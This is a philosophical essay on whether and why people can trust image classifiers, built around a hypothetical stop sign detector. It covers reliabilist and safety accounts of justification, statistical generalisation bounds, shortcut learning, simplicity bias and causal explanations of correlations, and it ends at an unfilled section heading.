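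James Beebe divides a process by every factor that makes a statistical difference to its success. For a classifier that recognizes signs, these factors include daylight, the angle, the dirt on the sign and the make of the camera, and there is no obvious place to stop. Dutant and Olsson prove that Beebe's method either gives no definite answer or goes on dividing until each type of process produces only true beliefs or only false ones. Every true belief then counts as reliably formed, so reliability means no more than truth. Buijsman repeats Jack Lyons's example of someone who multiplies by adding. Adding gives the right answer for 2 × 2, so it is perfectly reliable if we describe the process as "adding when both numbers are 2".

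His own proposal restricts the range in two ways. First, it counts only cases with similar content, meaning those where the user comes to believe "there is a stop sign" or where that belief would have been correct. This includes missed signs as well as false alarms, and excludes the static that made the dead light look reliable. The content belongs to the user's belief, so Alfred can accept this restriction without giving the blink a meaning. Second, among these cases, it counts only inputs sufficiently similar to the actual one, allowing for plausible changes such as different lighting but not for bizarre ones such as a face with a third eye.

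Measuring reliability locally often gives sensible results. Buijsman discusses programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group they did worst on. An average over everyone would suggest that all users are moderately justified in trusting the program's guess. Measured locally, a user is justified in trusting a guess about a white man's photograph but not about the others, which seems a better description.

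Buijsman also requires that the success be non-accidental. In a variation on the barn case by David Henderson and Terence Horgan, a woman called Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and it was yellow. From this she concluded that every yellow building is a barn, and in her area, by luck, this is true. Buijsman says that she is unjustified, but he leaves a full account of "non-accidental" for later work. He does say that calibration, such as training on similar data, makes success non-accidental. This is awkward in the case of the network that responds to the archive clerk's white dots. Training fitted it to those dots, so its success in the archive is non-accidental in this sense, and people who use it there would be justified in believing it.

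### Who chooses the similarity measure

Whether the detector is reliable depends on which photographs count as similar. Suppose the light blinks at 75% of stop signs at dusk and at 20% of signs that are partly covered. For a photograph of a sign at dusk with a branch across it, the detector does fairly well if similar photographs are those with similar light, but very badly if they are those in which something hides part of the sign. Buijsman insists that we fix the range before looking at the success rate, which stops a manufacturer from choosing whichever measure of similarity gives the better score. But an honest engineer could reasonably have chosen either measure in advance.

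Buijsman mentions that computer scientists have formulas for the distance between two inputs, and the obvious one for photographs compares them pixel by pixel. This measure often gives the wrong answer. If a fence's black and white bars are each one pixel wide in the picture, moving the camera sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so the two pictures are almost as far apart as possible by this measure. A distant stop sign might fill a square of 12 by 12 pixels. Painting it out changes 144 pixels of 40,000, or 0.36%, so the pictures with and without the sign count as close neighbours.

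A related difficulty arises in mathematical work on robustness, the stability of a classifier's answers under small changes to the input. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers the common definition on which a classifier gives an answer robustly if it gives the same answer to every input within some fixed distance. Suppose that every "stop sign" answer is robust, and that any realistic photograph can be turned into any other through a chain of realistic photographs, each within that distance of the one before. If the classifier calls one photograph a stop sign, it must give the same answer to the next photograph in the chain, then to the one after that, and so on to a photograph of an empty field. The classifier therefore calls every realistic photograph a stop sign.

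If we let the distance shrink near the borderline, the requirement becomes too easy to meet. Hornischer's example is a stop sign classifier. A typical network's output changes smoothly with its input, so if the output is above the threshold for one photograph, it is also above the threshold for every input within some tiny distance of that photograph. Every such classifier is then robust, however badly its builders trained it. Hornischer adds that the right way to measure distance is generally considered an open problem.

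The chain argument doesn't apply to Buijsman's proposal, because he requires a high share of correct answers among the neighbours rather than the same answer to all of them. His proposal is closer to another version that Hornischer considers, in which the weighted share has to pass a threshold such as 70%. Nearer inputs get more weight in that version, but someone still has to choose the weights.

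For the stop sign detector, this raises Cappelen and Dever's problem again. Many properties separate the two piles, and any of these properties can make photographs alike. A white stop sign resembles the signs in the positive pile in outline, and a red lorry resembles them in colour. To decide which resemblance should count, we need to know what stop signs are and how they vary. People know this, so the choice need not be arbitrary, but neither the network nor its training photographs can supply that knowledge.

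### A belief that could not easily have been false

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, agrees with reliabilists that an accurate classifier may well justify its users' beliefs. But he argues that trust requires more than justification, because users must also be in a position to know that the outputs are correct. His main example is a Covid detector that partly relied on the space above the patient's shoulders in chest X-rays.

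The stopped clock is a familiar example of the difference between justification and knowledge. Someone looks at a clot that says 8:14, not realizing that it stopped long ago, and believes that it is 8:14, which happens to be true. The belief is justified because reading clocks is a reliable way of telling the time, but it is true only by luck, so most philosophers deny that it is knowledge.

Vandenburgh thinks the Covid detector differs from the clock case because the clock reader uses a good method and is unlucky in the clock, while the detector's method itself depends on luck. He therefore prefers to compare the detector to purely statistical evidence. For example, a bus causes a crash, nobody saw which company it belonged to, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus would be right four times out of five in cases like this, but a court would not hold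 the company liable on that basis, and we would not say that anyone knew it was responsible.

The Blue Bus comparison fits some classifiers better than others. It fits perfectly if stop signs appear in 2% of photographs and the light never comes on, because "no stop sign" is then right 98% of the time without using any information from the photograph. (Vandenburgh makes the same point about a disease that 2% of patients have.) It fits the archive network less well, because that network's dots come from a clerk who looked at each picture. Each blink therefore carries information about the picture, whereas the Blue Bus company's share of the traffic carries none about the particular crash.

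To sort out such cases, Vandenburgh uses the safety condition, which several philosophers have proposed as a requirement for knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. More exactly, it must be true in every situation close to the actual one in which the person still holds it. In the clock case, the belief is unsafe because a minute later the clock would still have shown 8:14. In the Blue Bus case, another company's bus could easily have caused the crash, and the traffic figures would have been the same. In barn country, the driver could easily have been looking at a façade.

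Whether the archive network passes depends on how careful the clerk is. If the clerk checks every dot twice, a dotted picture without a stop sign is a remote possibility and the blink is safe. If the clerk often dots the wrong picture, even the correct blinks are unsafe. Deliberate deception also matters only when it is likely. Vandenburgh argues that a classifier can provide knowledge even if someone could fool it, as long as no such trick is likely where the classifier is in use. Visitors to the zoo, for example, know a zebra when they see one, even though people can paint mules to look like zebras.

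Safety also requires a measure of closeness, and Vandenburgh says that distance between images won't work. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, most of the pixels in the X-ray might be different, but the situation would be very close to the actual one. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the two images are identical, but the situations are far apart. Vandenburgh relies on our judgments about which possibilities are close and leaves a formal measure to others. So the choice that was a problem for Buijsman's proposal remains, although our judgments about what could easily have happened are perhaps firmer than those about which images look alike.

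### Wrong features and accurate answers

Vandenburgh also says that knowledge requires an answer based on the right features. He connects this requirement to safety with the example of a program that tells gulls from warblers partly by whether the picture contains water. The program may do well, since gulls spend their time near water. But a warbler could easily have been sitting in the same spot, and the program would have labeled it a gull.

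A network can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other, as he shows with a small calculation. Let *x* be 1 if there is a stop sign and 0 if not, and let *y* be 1 if there is a metal pole and 0 if not. (The signs and poles are added here for illustration.) A network computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*, and its light blinks if *z* is above 0.5. The value of *z* is 1.3 with a sign and a pole, 1 with a sign alone, and 0 without a sign. The network uses the pole, which it shouldn't, but it never makes a mistake, and its blinks are safe. Evidence that a network uses an irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to suspect that its answers are unsafe, but not proof.

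Reliabilists can go further and say that wrong features matter only if they make the classifier less accurate in use, a reply Vandenburgh attributes to Mishra. If two bird programs are equally accurate on the pictures their users will take, preferring the one that ignores water looks like a matter of taste. If the users are likely to photograph warblers by the sea, the program that relies on water will already be less accurate over the right range of pictures, so we don't need a separate rule about features.

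Vandenburgh answers that we need knowledge before we may stop inquiring and act, which is why the court looks for a witness. This is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A driver should brake at a blink that is right 89% of the time, or even 45% of the time, because braking does little harm and missing a stop sign may kill someone. A bank that refuses a loan, or a police force that arrests a suspect, owes the person more than high average reliability. Even there, the reliabilist could say that they owe the person fairness, and that the court's refusal to blame Blue Bus has more to do with justice than with belief.

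The reply has a weakness as practical advice, because it relies on accuracy in use, which nobody knows before the classifier is in use. A builder who learns that the network responds to white dots has an excellent reason to expect failures outside the archive before any occur. Reliabilists can accept this, since they regard the dots as evidence about reliability and deny only that the dots matter for any further reason.

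Philosophers have raised many problems for the plain safety condition. Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, accepts that safety is not necessary for knowledge and cannot always explain the cases it was meant to explain. He proposes "causal safety" instead, which is meant to capture the non-accidental relation between facts and evidence that knowledge requires. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* already refers to this causal version, although it argues mainly from the plain one. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, reach a conclusion about machine learning similar to Vandenburgh's, but with a different argument. They consider a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but such systems sometimes malfunction and the doctor can't check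 the output. They argue that, from the doctor's perspective, the belief could easily be false, so the doctor doesn't know. By the same argument, even if a detector responded to all the right features, its users would not know that its output was correct if they couldn't tell whether it was working properly.

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe both Buijsman's and Vandenburgh's papers as part of a promising line of research, but ask whether conditions of this kind are compatible with good statistical practice. There is a tension, because a test on labelled photographs measures average accuracy, while safety concerns a single blink and the situations close to it. A detector that is right 98% of the time may be safe on every clear day and unsafe whenever it rains, and the driver cannot tell from the average alone whether it is safe that day.

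## What success on past photographs proves mathematically

A small example shows how many rules can fit the same finite set of photographs. Suppose a detector registers only whether the main object in a photograph is red, whether it is eight-sided, and whether it stands at a junction. These three yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of photograph. A rule assigns "blink" or "dark" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the two piles contain only four of the eight kinds.

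| Red | Eight-sided | At a junction | Pile | Rule "eight-sided" | Rule "red and at a junction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | positive | blink | blink |
| yes | no | no | negative | dark | dark |
| no | no | yes | negative | dark | dark |
| no | no | no | negative | dark | dark |
| yes | yes | no | neither | blink | dark |
| yes | no | yes | neither | dark | blink |
| no | yes | yes | neither | blink | dark |
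| no | yes | no | neither | blink | dark |

A rule that fits the piles must match the top four rows but can give either answer in each of the bottom four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit perfectly. On each untested kind, eight of them blink and eight stay dark. The two rules in the table are both short and natural, yet they give opposite answers for every kind of photograph that the piles leave out. Whatever the right answers are, one of the 16 rules gets all four untested kinds right, four get three right, six get two, four get one, and one gets none. The average is exactly half, the same as we would expect from tossing a coin.

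The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle in the 1950s. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. Similarly, a detector could blink at stop signs until the end of 2030 and at school buses from then on.

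Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it. So even if we were certain that past patterns will continue, we would still have to decide which patterns to extend.

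### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this kind of counting into the no-free-lunch theorems. If we average over all possible ways of labelling the unseen cases, every learning procedure gets half of them wrong, even one that picks the candidate that did *worst* in testing. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) still holds that we have no a priori basis for preferring one learner's hypothesis to another's. If these theorems settled the question, Cappelen and Dever would hardly need the causal step in their argument.

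Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept the mathematics but reject this interpretation. The average gives every possible labelling the same weight, which in the example means treating the 16 rules as equally likely. If we then see a fifth kind of photograph, eight rules remain, and they split four to four on each kind we haven't seen. After seven kinds, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. Equal weights therefore amount to assuming that we can't learn anything about unseen kinds from the ones we have seen, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no good reason to assume this.

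Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a weaker claim is still true. Every procedure that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. A successful procedure must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference among rules that fit the data equally well, and the bias must suit the task. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf similarly write in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that the only chance for learning is to exclude artificial cases. Many standard methods take the bias as a separate input, a set of candidate rules that the user chooses, and mathematicians can prove that such a method does nearly as well as the best candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the method and the bias are much harder to separate in deep networks.

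The theorems give no reason to expect the stop sign detector to fail on new photographs, but they do show that if it succeeds, the two piles of training photographs cannot fully explain why.

### The held-out reply

The strongest reply to the two-pile argument is that builders do not have to guess whether the bias suits the task. They can test the network on the held-out photographs. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how misleading such a test is likely to be:

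P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Here *A* is the network's true accuracy, the probability that it is right about a photograph drawn at random from the source. *Â* is its measured accuracy on *n* held-out photographs. ε is the gap between *Â* and *A* that would worry us, and P is the probability of a gap at least that large.

Suppose the builders hold out 3,000 photographs, some with stop signs and some without. For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives √(ln 40 / 6,000), or about 0.025. If the network gets 2,850 of the 3,000 right, its measured accuracy is 95%, and its true accuracy is between about 92.5% and 97.5% at that confidence level. Because ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, the builders would need about 18,400 photographs to reduce it to one percentage point.

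A perfect score supports a much tighter bound. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting all 3,000 answers right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.1%. The builders can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A network that was wrong about one photograph in 20 would have less than one chance in 10⁶⁶ of making no errors.

Neither calculation uses the number of rules that fit the piles, the number of weights in the network or the property S. Training never had access to the held-out photographs, so only an extraordinary coincidence could have led it to a rule that is right about those 3,000 and wrong about most others, even though countless rules fit both the piles and the held-out photographs but fail everywhere else. A match on held-out photographs is therefore an excellent reason to expect a match on further photographs from the same source,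 and the last step of Cappelen and Dever's argument is wrong as a general claim about new photographs.

The bound is only an average, however, so the mistakes could all be of one rare kind, such as signs half covered in snow. If 2% of the held-out photographs contain stop signs, the test includes just 60 such photographs. Getting all 60 right shows only that the network misses fewer than about 5% of stop signs. A builder who cares about missed signs should hold out thousands of photographs that contain one.

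### Why the training piles cannot do the same job

Hoeffding's inequality requires a classifier that is fixed before anyone draws the photographs used to grade it. Builders therefore can't save effort by applying it to the photographs in the piles, even though the network sorts those correctly too, because training picks the classifier for doing well on them. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, and we learn nothing about that person's coin by choosing them afterwards. Similarly, a network that had merely memorised the positive pile would get a perfect score on both piles. As Grote and colleagues explain, using the same data to pick a classifier and to estimate its accuracy tends to make the estimate too high.

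The piles can provide a guarantee of their own, but it is weaker. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out a bound that allows for the choice. Before looking at the data, someone divides a total weight of 1 among all the candidate rules. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

where P is now the weight of the rule and δ is the risk of failure that we accept. If one rule has all the weight, nobody has chosen anything, and this is the one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound. With 3,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 2.2 percentage points. If the 256 rules of the example share the weight equally, it is 3.8 points. But if a network has 60 million weights, each of which could take just two values, and we treat all the settings alike, the margin is over 8,000 points,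 which is useless.

Giving most of the weight to rules with short descriptions produces a useful bound for a network that engineers can compress into a small file. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They showed, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6%. This guarantee comes from training data, though a held-out test would normally give a much tighter one.

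### Using a test set more than once

Builders usually test several networks and keep the best. If they train 100 and install the one with the highest held-out score, that score is probably a little higher than the network's true accuracy. To allow for this, we can require all 100 measured accuracies to be close to the true ones at once. The 40 in the formula becomes 40 × 100, and the margin for 3,000 photographs grows from 2.5 points to 3.7. For a million networks, it is 5.4. Sterkenburg and Grünwald emphasise how slowly the margin grows, since it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

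The calculation assumes that the builders chose all the candidates before they looked at any results. If they study the mistakes on the held-out photographs, adjust the network and test it again on the same photographs, they have begun to train on the test set, and the simple formula no longer applies. Grote and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that a test set can be used only once. A builder who has already used one should treat its score as a guide to development and collect new photographs for the final test.

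### The same-source assumption

All these bounds depend on the same-source assumption that new cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution as the training and test cases. Both the independence and the shared distribution can fail. For example, 3,000 frames of video from one drive past ten junctions are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than ten independent photographs. A perfect score on ten independent photographs shows only that the error rate is below about 26%.

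A change of source is a more serious problem. The archive network, which responds to a clerk's white dots, would make no mistakes on a held-out test drawn from the archive, because the clerk dotted those pictures too. The resulting bound would be correct for pictures in the archive but would give no information about pictures from the road. A held-out test therefore cannot show whether a network responds to stop signs or to something that always accompanies them in the source. The detector that switches to school buses in 2031 presents the same problem, because every photograph available for testing predates the switch.

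Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, argue that builders pay too little attention to how they collect photographs. They point out that ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images, is 18 orders of magnitude smaller than a lower estimate of the number of distinguishable images. Under random sampling, the size of the population doesn't matter, so this figure is less worrying than it looks. A poll of 3,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for one of 3 million. Their point about selection is much stronger, because nobody draws photographs at random from all possible scenes. A collection may, for example, have the light coming from the same direction in every picture. They note that epidemiologists, who have studied such problems for decades, have catalogued 22 kinds of bias in choosing a sample. Experiments are needed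 to measure how much accuracy networks lose on newly collected photographs.

The held-out reply refutes the two-pile argument for photographs from the same source, but not for photographs from elsewhere. To cover those as well, a builder needs some reason to think that training tends to find the target category itself.

### Networks that can fit random labels

Statisticians used to explain success on new data by the limits of the learner. If a learner can choose from only a few rules, one of them is unlikely to fit thousands of photographs by luck. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that this explanation does not work for deep networks. They replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, leaving nothing to learn, and popular networks still fitted the training pictures almost perfectly. The same networks did well on new pictures when trained on the correct labels.

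The held-out reply still stands, because a network trained on random labels would fail a held-out test. But the result does mean that the ability to fit the piles shows nothing about what a network has learned, and that something must lead training to the good rules among the vast number that fit.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), suggest that neural networks do well on new inputs because they favor simple rules. They studied a larger version of the 256-rule example, with seven yes-or-no features, which give 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If training covers 64 of the inputs, about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit, and one picked at random from these does no better than chance on the other 64.

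A network with random weights is more likely to compute a given simple rule than a given complex one. The team set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. They measured a rule's complexity by how far they could compress its list of 128 answers. For example, "Blink if the first feature is present" gives 64 identical answers followed by 64 opposite ones, which compresses very well. The probability of a rule fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The number of rules grows exponentially with complexity, but this roughly cancelled out the fall in probability, so simple rules had a real chance of being found despite being far fewer.

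To test whether this preference explained the networks' success, the team weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The altered networks still fitted the 64 training inputs, but they did much worse on the rest when the correct rule was simple. When the rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. The team found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, although those tasks were too large for the full calculation. This is good evidence that the preference matters, because changing it changed performance. The team adds that simplicity is probably only one of many biases, and that the full question of why networks generalise remains open.

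Wilson argues that none of this is unique to neural networks. A high-degree polynomial with a penalty on its higher powers will fit a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise. It can represent almost anything, though the penalty mildly favors simple curves.

Researchers disagree about why networks tend to learn good solutions. The step-by-step adjustment of the weights may favor them, or the network's design may make them so common that almost any search would find them. Using small networks and 30, 300 or 600 training pictures, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared ordinary training with an estimate of what random sampling would find among weight settings that fit the training pictures perfectly. The advantage of ordinary training generally shrank as the number of pictures grew, which suggests that the design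 matters more when data are plentiful.

### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the appeal to simplicity leaves a gap. Theorems in the older theory connect a *small set* of candidate rules with success on new data, whether or not each rule in the set is simple. The new explanations rely on the simplicity of the single rule that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects that simplicity with success on new data.

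Wilson's bound on a rule's error rate is tighter the more weight the rule was given in advance, whether or not the rule is simple, so it doesn't prove that simple rules are more accurate. Suppose we give half the total weight to an extremely complicated rule, and it then fits 3,000 training photographs perfectly. Its error rate is below 2.5% with 95% confidence, just as it would be for a simple rule with the same weight. Simple rules get tighter bounds only because we choose to give more weight to rules with short descriptions. That choice helps if short rules happen to fit the task, which is an assumption about the task.

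How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to state it, as with Goodman's "green" and "grue". In the table, "eight-sided" takes one feature to state. Suppose we replace that feature with "squared", which applies to things that are both eight-sided and at a junction, or neither. The rule "eight-sided" then becomes "squared and at a junction, or neither squared nor at a junction". A network's design and the pixels it receives determine its language, so we have to find out whether stop signs are simple in that language rather than decide it ourselves.

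### A simple category or a simple shortcut

Even if training does favour simple rules, the simplest rule that fits may be a shortcut, a feature that separates the categories in the training data but not in other settings. A white dot is surely simpler to detect than a stop sign. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which of the two a network will use. They treat learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys the training labels. The message has to describe the rule once and then correct its errors on each of the *N* photographs:

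total cost = cost of the rule + *N* × (extra cost per photograph)

In an invented example, a colour shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of corrections per photograph, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1. For 1,000 photographs, the shortcut has the smaller total, at 600 bits against 1,200. For 10,000, the shape rule does, at 2,100 bits against 5,100. The totals are equal at 2,500 photographs.

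The team tested the idea on networks that sorted pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an imperfect clue to the answer. So was a small pattern at the edge of the picture, which was highly predictive but hard to learn because it came in many versions. In the colour experiments, networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the edge-pattern experiments, networks relied on shape until they had enough data to learn the patterns, then switched to the patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. So more data of the same kind can lead a network to learn the target category, but it can also lead the network to abandon that category for a more complex shortcut.

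Under the formula, a shortcut that separates the two piles perfectly needs no corrections, so additional photographs add nothing to its total length. A shape rule can at best equal that. If the shortcut is also shorter to describe, its total remains shorter for every value of *N*. Another million dotted photographs would therefore not help the archive network. Someone has to supply photographs in which the dot appears without the sign, or the sign without the dot.

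Other experiments find that the preference can help or hurt. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the shortcut is a single pixel added to pictures of digits. Standard training concentrated on whichever was more prominent, the digit or the pixel. It therefore did better than Muon, a newer method that learns both at once, when the pixel was faint, and worse when the pixel was bright. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that networks learn shortcuts faster than the intended features early in training, and proves this for a simplified model when the shortcut is easy and common enough. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that image classifiers tend to do better when the strength of the preference suits the task. These results give a builder no general reason to expect that a classifier has learned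 to detect stop signs rather than a shortcut.

### Whether the justification is circular

If the detector passes its held-out test and the builders want to use it in a new town, they must assume that photographs there will be sufficiently like those in the test. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that this is an inductive inference made by people, and that the network's own inferences depend on it. The builders cannot justify it by the similarity of earlier towns without assuming that the next town will be like them. Hoeffding's inequality cannot justify it either, because it takes the same-source assumption as a premise.

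David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century. We cannot show by logic alone that the future will resemble the past, and if we argue that it always has, we assume what we set out to prove. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think justifying a classifier eventually leads back to this problem. Each assumption rests on an earlier inference with assumptions of its own, and soon these have nothing to do with machine learning.

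Spelda and Stritecky propose to give up on proving reliability and use a weaker guarantee from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. It concerns a method that averages the predictions of several others over many rounds, giving exponentially more weight to those that have succeeded more often. However the world behaves, the averaging method's success rate after *n* rounds is at most 1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*) below that of the best of the *m* methods it averages. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most 8.5 percentage points, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. This guarantee needs no same-source assumption, so it avoids the circle. But it only compares the average with the methods behind it, so if all ten are bad at recognising stop signs in the new town, the average is too. The averaging method also needs feedback after each round on which predictions were right, and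 a driver who passes a missed stop sign may never learn of it.

Hume's problem applies equally to Alfred, the medical student with the measles photographs, and people who count tree rings. But people who count tree rings can explain why their method works. A tree in a temperate climate grows quickly in spring and slowly later in the year, which produces one ring a year. This also explains why the rings can mislead in places without marked seasons. The builders of the detector have a long record of success but no comparable explanation of how stop signs produce the blinks.

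## Whether a causal link joins stop signs to the output

People who count tree rings trust the match between rings and years because they know what produces it. Cappelen and Dever argue more generally that if some causal structure created a correlation, we have a reason to expect it to continue, even if we don't fully understand the causes. They think the stop sign detector gives us no such reason. We know that a causal connection runs from S to the output, and in their view it "trumps" the connection from stop signs that we wanted. That leaves only what they call a "coincidental convergence" of S and stop signs in the piles.

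### Why a middle step displaces nothing

The network may respond to stop signs through S, as a thermometer responds to temperature through the expansion of its mercury. A stop sign reflects light into a camera, the camera records pixel values that have property S, and the network turns those values into a blink. If S is a middle step in this chain, the link from S to the output is the last part of the link from stop signs to the output.

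If nearer causes displaced more distant ones, human drivers wouldn't respond to stop signs either. Light from a sign produces a pattern of activity in a driver's retina, and this pattern is a nearer cause of the driver's response than the sign is. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, think it reasonable to assume that causation happens between the real things a camera captures, not between the pixels. So S has causes of its own, in the scene, the camera or the later handling of the file, and we need to know which.

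If S means whatever makes this network blink, then S does make the stop sign irrelevant in one sense, because once we know that a photograph has S, learning that it contains a stop sign doesn't help us predict the blink. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this "screening off", and he expected intermediate causes in a chain to screen off earlier ones. For example, if we know how far the mercury in a thermometer has expanded, learning the temperature doesn't help us predict the reading. So we should expect screening off if stop signs cause the blinks by way of S.

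Unfortunately, a chain and a fork produce the same pattern, as Hitchcock and Rédei point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020). In a chain, the first thing causes the second and the second causes the third. In a fork, the middle thing causes both of the others. Suppose that the council puts stop signs at junctions, and that the network responds to the shape of the junction. The junction then screens off the sign from the blink, although the sign does not cause the blink and the light would still blink if the council took the sign down.

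Cappelen and Dever have a point here. We know only the part of the process that starts at the pixels, and nothing in the two piles shows that S lies on a causal chain from the sign. The sign helped to cause every photograph in the positive pile, but S may belong to a part of the picture that the sign did not affect. "Trumps" is still the wrong word, because the link from S to the output is equally compatible with a chain and a fork, and so gives us no reason to think that the link from stop signs is missing. The builders lack evidence that this link exists, which again supports only the more modest conclusion, about their reasons for trusting the network.

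### Four sources of a match

The match between S and stop signs might itself be evidence of a causal structure. In *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death, Reichenbach proposed what philosophers now call the common cause principle. It concerns events A and B that happen together more often than they would if they were independent:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

According to the principle, either A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event causes both and screens them off from each other. In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. Hitchcock and Rédei suppose that the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and that each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent,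 they would coincide on about 2.9% of nights, but they coincide on 7.3%.

S is a property of a finished photograph, so it can't have caused the sign to be in the street. That leaves two of Reichenbach's explanations, that the sign caused S or that something else caused both. A match in a collection of photographs can also come from how someone assembled the collection, or from chance.

If the sign itself produces S, S might be a red octagonal outline. S stops matching stop signs when snow, fading or a redesign changes how the signs look, or when something else looks the same, such as a shop's red octagonal logo. Changing only the surroundings doesn't affect the match.

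If a junction produces both the stop sign and S, S might be the layout of the road. The match between S and stop signs can then break without any change in how the signs look. The council might replace most of them with traffic lights, or put up new ones at car park exits.

The third source is the collection. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, imagine training photographs in which every picture of a fire truck also has a short horizontal blue line, and no other picture has one. A learner could pick up "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line". Rotating the line would defeat only the first of these rules, changing its colour would defeat the first two, and removing it would defeat all three. Thesing and colleagues call such rules "false structures" and conjecture that deep networks generally learn them. Their definition is very broad, because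 a false structure only has to agree with the correct answer on every training picture and disagree on at least one other. A detector that was right on every training picture but missed one stop sign in a billion elsewhere would have learned one. They add that one could measure how often a false structure disagrees with the correct answer, which a user of the detector would want to know.

Selecting photographs can create a match between stop signs and an unrelated feature. Suppose that 200 street scenes have stop signs and 200 don't, and that half of each group are sunny. A volunteer who likes bright pictures of signs keeps 100 sunny ones and 20 cloudy ones, then keeps 20 sunny and 100 cloudy scenes without signs. Now 83% of the stop sign pictures are sunny, against 17% of the others, although sunshine and stop signs were unrelated in the original 400 scenes. Differences in date can also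 create a match. Hitchcock and Rédei discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's observation that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread. Similarly, if most of the pictures with stop signs date from 2024 and most of those without date from 2016, anything that changed in between, from car designs to cameras, will help to separate the two groups. Such matches are likely to fail on photographs collected by someone else.

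The archive clerk's white dots are an awkward case for Cappelen and Dever. The clerk adds a dot because the picture contains a stop sign, so the sign is a cause of the blink. The archive network therefore has the kind of causal link that they thought would make a correlation trustworthy, but it is useless on the road, where no clerk adds dots. Their principle needs a qualification. A causal structure gives us a reason to trust a match only where we have reason to think that the same structure is still at work.

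Chance is the last source of such matches, and the only one that strictly produces coincidences. Suppose each pile has just five photographs. A property present in half of all scenes and unconnected with stop signs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in all five positive photographs and none of the negative ones. Among 10,000 independent properties like this, we should expect about ten to separate the piles. The next few photographs will probably break such a match, even if nothing in the world changes.

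A good score on a large held-out test practically rules out chance, but not the other three sources. So the match between S and stop signs has a cause. The builders may not know what it is, and therefore may not know which changes would end the match.

### An octagon detector and a junction detector

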